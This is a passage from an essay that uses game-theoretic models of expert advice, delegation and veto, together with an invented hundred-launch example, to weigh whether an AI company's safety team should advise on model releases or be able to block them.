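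When *b* is close to 0, the team has little reason to exaggerate and can use many narrow ranges. The loss with advice shrinks to roughly *b*/3. The loss from letting the team decide is *b*², which is smaller still, but both are so small that the choice hardly matters. With *b* at 0.01, advice already removes 96 per cent of the loss the executive would have without it. This fits the success of advice at Coastal Command, where scientists and officers shared an aim.

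All these losses are the executive's, and the public may want something different. If the public wanted exactly as much caution as the safety team, its loss under advice at *b* = 0.1 would be about 0.041, which is the executive's loss plus *b*². It would lose nothing if the team decided, however large *b* became. An executive should therefore stop trusting the team with his own interests once *b* passes 0.289, but this doesn't limit how much authority the public should want the team to have.

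### Why full authority is not a veto

Dessein's result does not show that safety teams should have a veto, because a team that decides everything can choose any level of caution, while a team with a veto can only accept or refuse what the executive proposes. The veto he studied belonged to the decision-maker, who let the expert choose but kept the right to refuse. He found that keeping this right usually left the decision-maker worse off unless the disagreement with the expert was extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that this result fails in another reasonable model.

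*Strategic information transmission with sender's approval* (Forges and Renault, 2020) analyses a situation closer to that of a safety team. An expert sends a message, the decision-maker makes a proposal, and the expert may reject it. A rejection is very bad for the decision-maker.

Suppose a model needs stronger protection against either hackers or people making biological weapons, and the company has time to add only one. The safety team knows which protection is needed and will veto a release with the wrong one. If the team says nothing, the executive has to guess and risks a veto. If it tells him, he can propose a release it will accept, so both sides gain from the truth. Forges and Renault prove that an arrangement without vetoes always exists when there are only two possibilities, as in this example. With three, it may not exist, because the expert may gain by passing one case off as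 another.

A veto can therefore make a safety team more candid towards the executive. Shimizu's *Cheap Talk with an Exit Option* similarly finds that an expert's option to walk away makes advice more informative if leaving is fairly attractive to the expert and fairly bad for the decision-maker. Blackett, who could resign and return to a university, was in something like this position, but Dickins was not. However, *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that sharing power can improve communication when two activities reinforce each other but always worsens it when one can replace the other.

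The case for a veto is weaker if the only decision is whether to release a model. *Accept or Reject* examines this kind of choice and finds that advice leads to the same result as letting the expert decide, if the expert's bias is small and the decision-maker has no private information. Little detail is lost because the expert needs to convey only "yes" or "no". If the decision-maker does have private information, advice works better than either handing over the decision or requiring both to agree. An AI company's executives often know things that the safety team does not, such as a customer's needs or a competitor's plans, though the public may not want them to act on that knowledge.

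None of these models includes the engineers. They assume that the expert already knows the truth, and they concern what he will tell the person in charge. The main argument for keeping safety teams advisory is that a veto might stop them from learning the truth in the first place.

### A hundred launches

An invented example can show how much lost candour would matter. Suppose a company plans 100 launches. Ninety are safe and bring a benefit of 5 each. Ten are dangerous and do harm of 45 each. If the company launches everything, the benefits and the harm cancel out. Its safety team reviews every launch and flags eight of the dangerous ones and nine of the safe ones.

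| Arrangement | Safe launches | Dangerous launches | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Veto | 81 | 2 | 315 |
| Advice, ignored half the time at random | 85.5 | 6 | 157.5 |
| Advice, with seven false alarms and two true ones overridden | 88 | 4 | 260 |

Now suppose that the veto makes engineers less open, so that the team finds a smaller share *q* of the dangerous models, while false alarms stay the same. The gain from the veto is then 450*q* − 45, which is 315 when *q* is 80 per cent. The veto remains better than advice ignored at random until *q* falls to 45 per cent, a loss of nearly half the team's detections. If executives instead override advice with some skill, the veto loses its advantage when *q* falls to about 68 per cent, a loss of about a sixth.

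The result depends on how bad a dangerous launch is. At a harm of 45, one dangerous launch cancels the benefit of nine safe ones. The team raised nine false alarms, so if engineers are equally open under both arrangements, executives who override even one true warning cannot do better than the veto. If the harm were 17.5, the executives in the last row would do as well as the veto, and below that they would do better. The argument for a veto is therefore strongest for rare, catastrophic risks and weak for an update that might annoy users.

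A veto could also increase false alarms, because a team that learns less may become more suspicious and flag more safe models. If false alarms doubled to 18, the team would still have to find 78 per cent of the dangerous models to match the skilled executives, leaving almost no margin for any loss of candour. If a timid team let through half of the launches it had flagged, chosen at random, the gain would be 157.5, the same as when executives ignore half of its advice.

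A sign-off could do better than advice or a veto. If having to record each override led executives to override only the four clearest false alarms, the gain would be 335. But if they also launched one dangerous model by mistake, the gain would fall to 290, below the veto's 315.

### What gatekeeping does to disclosure

The example shows how much loss of candour a company could tolerate, but not how much it would lose. Schuett and colleagues argue that insiders get information more easily, but they base this on how organisations work and do not measure the difference. The NASA and OpenAI cases give conflicting evidence. Engineers who could refuse Starliner still lacked Boeing's data, while Kolter's committee could make OpenAI wait until the committee had the information it wanted. Neither case allows a comparison of the same people with and without the power to refuse.

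A company would have too few disasters to settle the question by counting them. It would need about 200 dangerous models under each arrangement to tell a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of 68 per cent with the usual statistical confidence. Small faults are far more common, so the company could learn more from them. It might count how many of the faults that surfaced after a release were known beforehand to somebody on the product team, and how many of those the safety team had heard of. If the second number fell after the safety team gained a veto but the first did not, engineers would probably be telling the safety team less.

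The company could also test both arrangements by randomly assigning the safety team a veto over some minor products and only an advisory role on others. Engineers would have less to lose if a minor product were delayed than if the company's best model were, so the trial might understate how much they would hide. If they still disclosed much less when the team held a veto, the company would have good reason to keep its researchers as advisers and give the veto to someone else.
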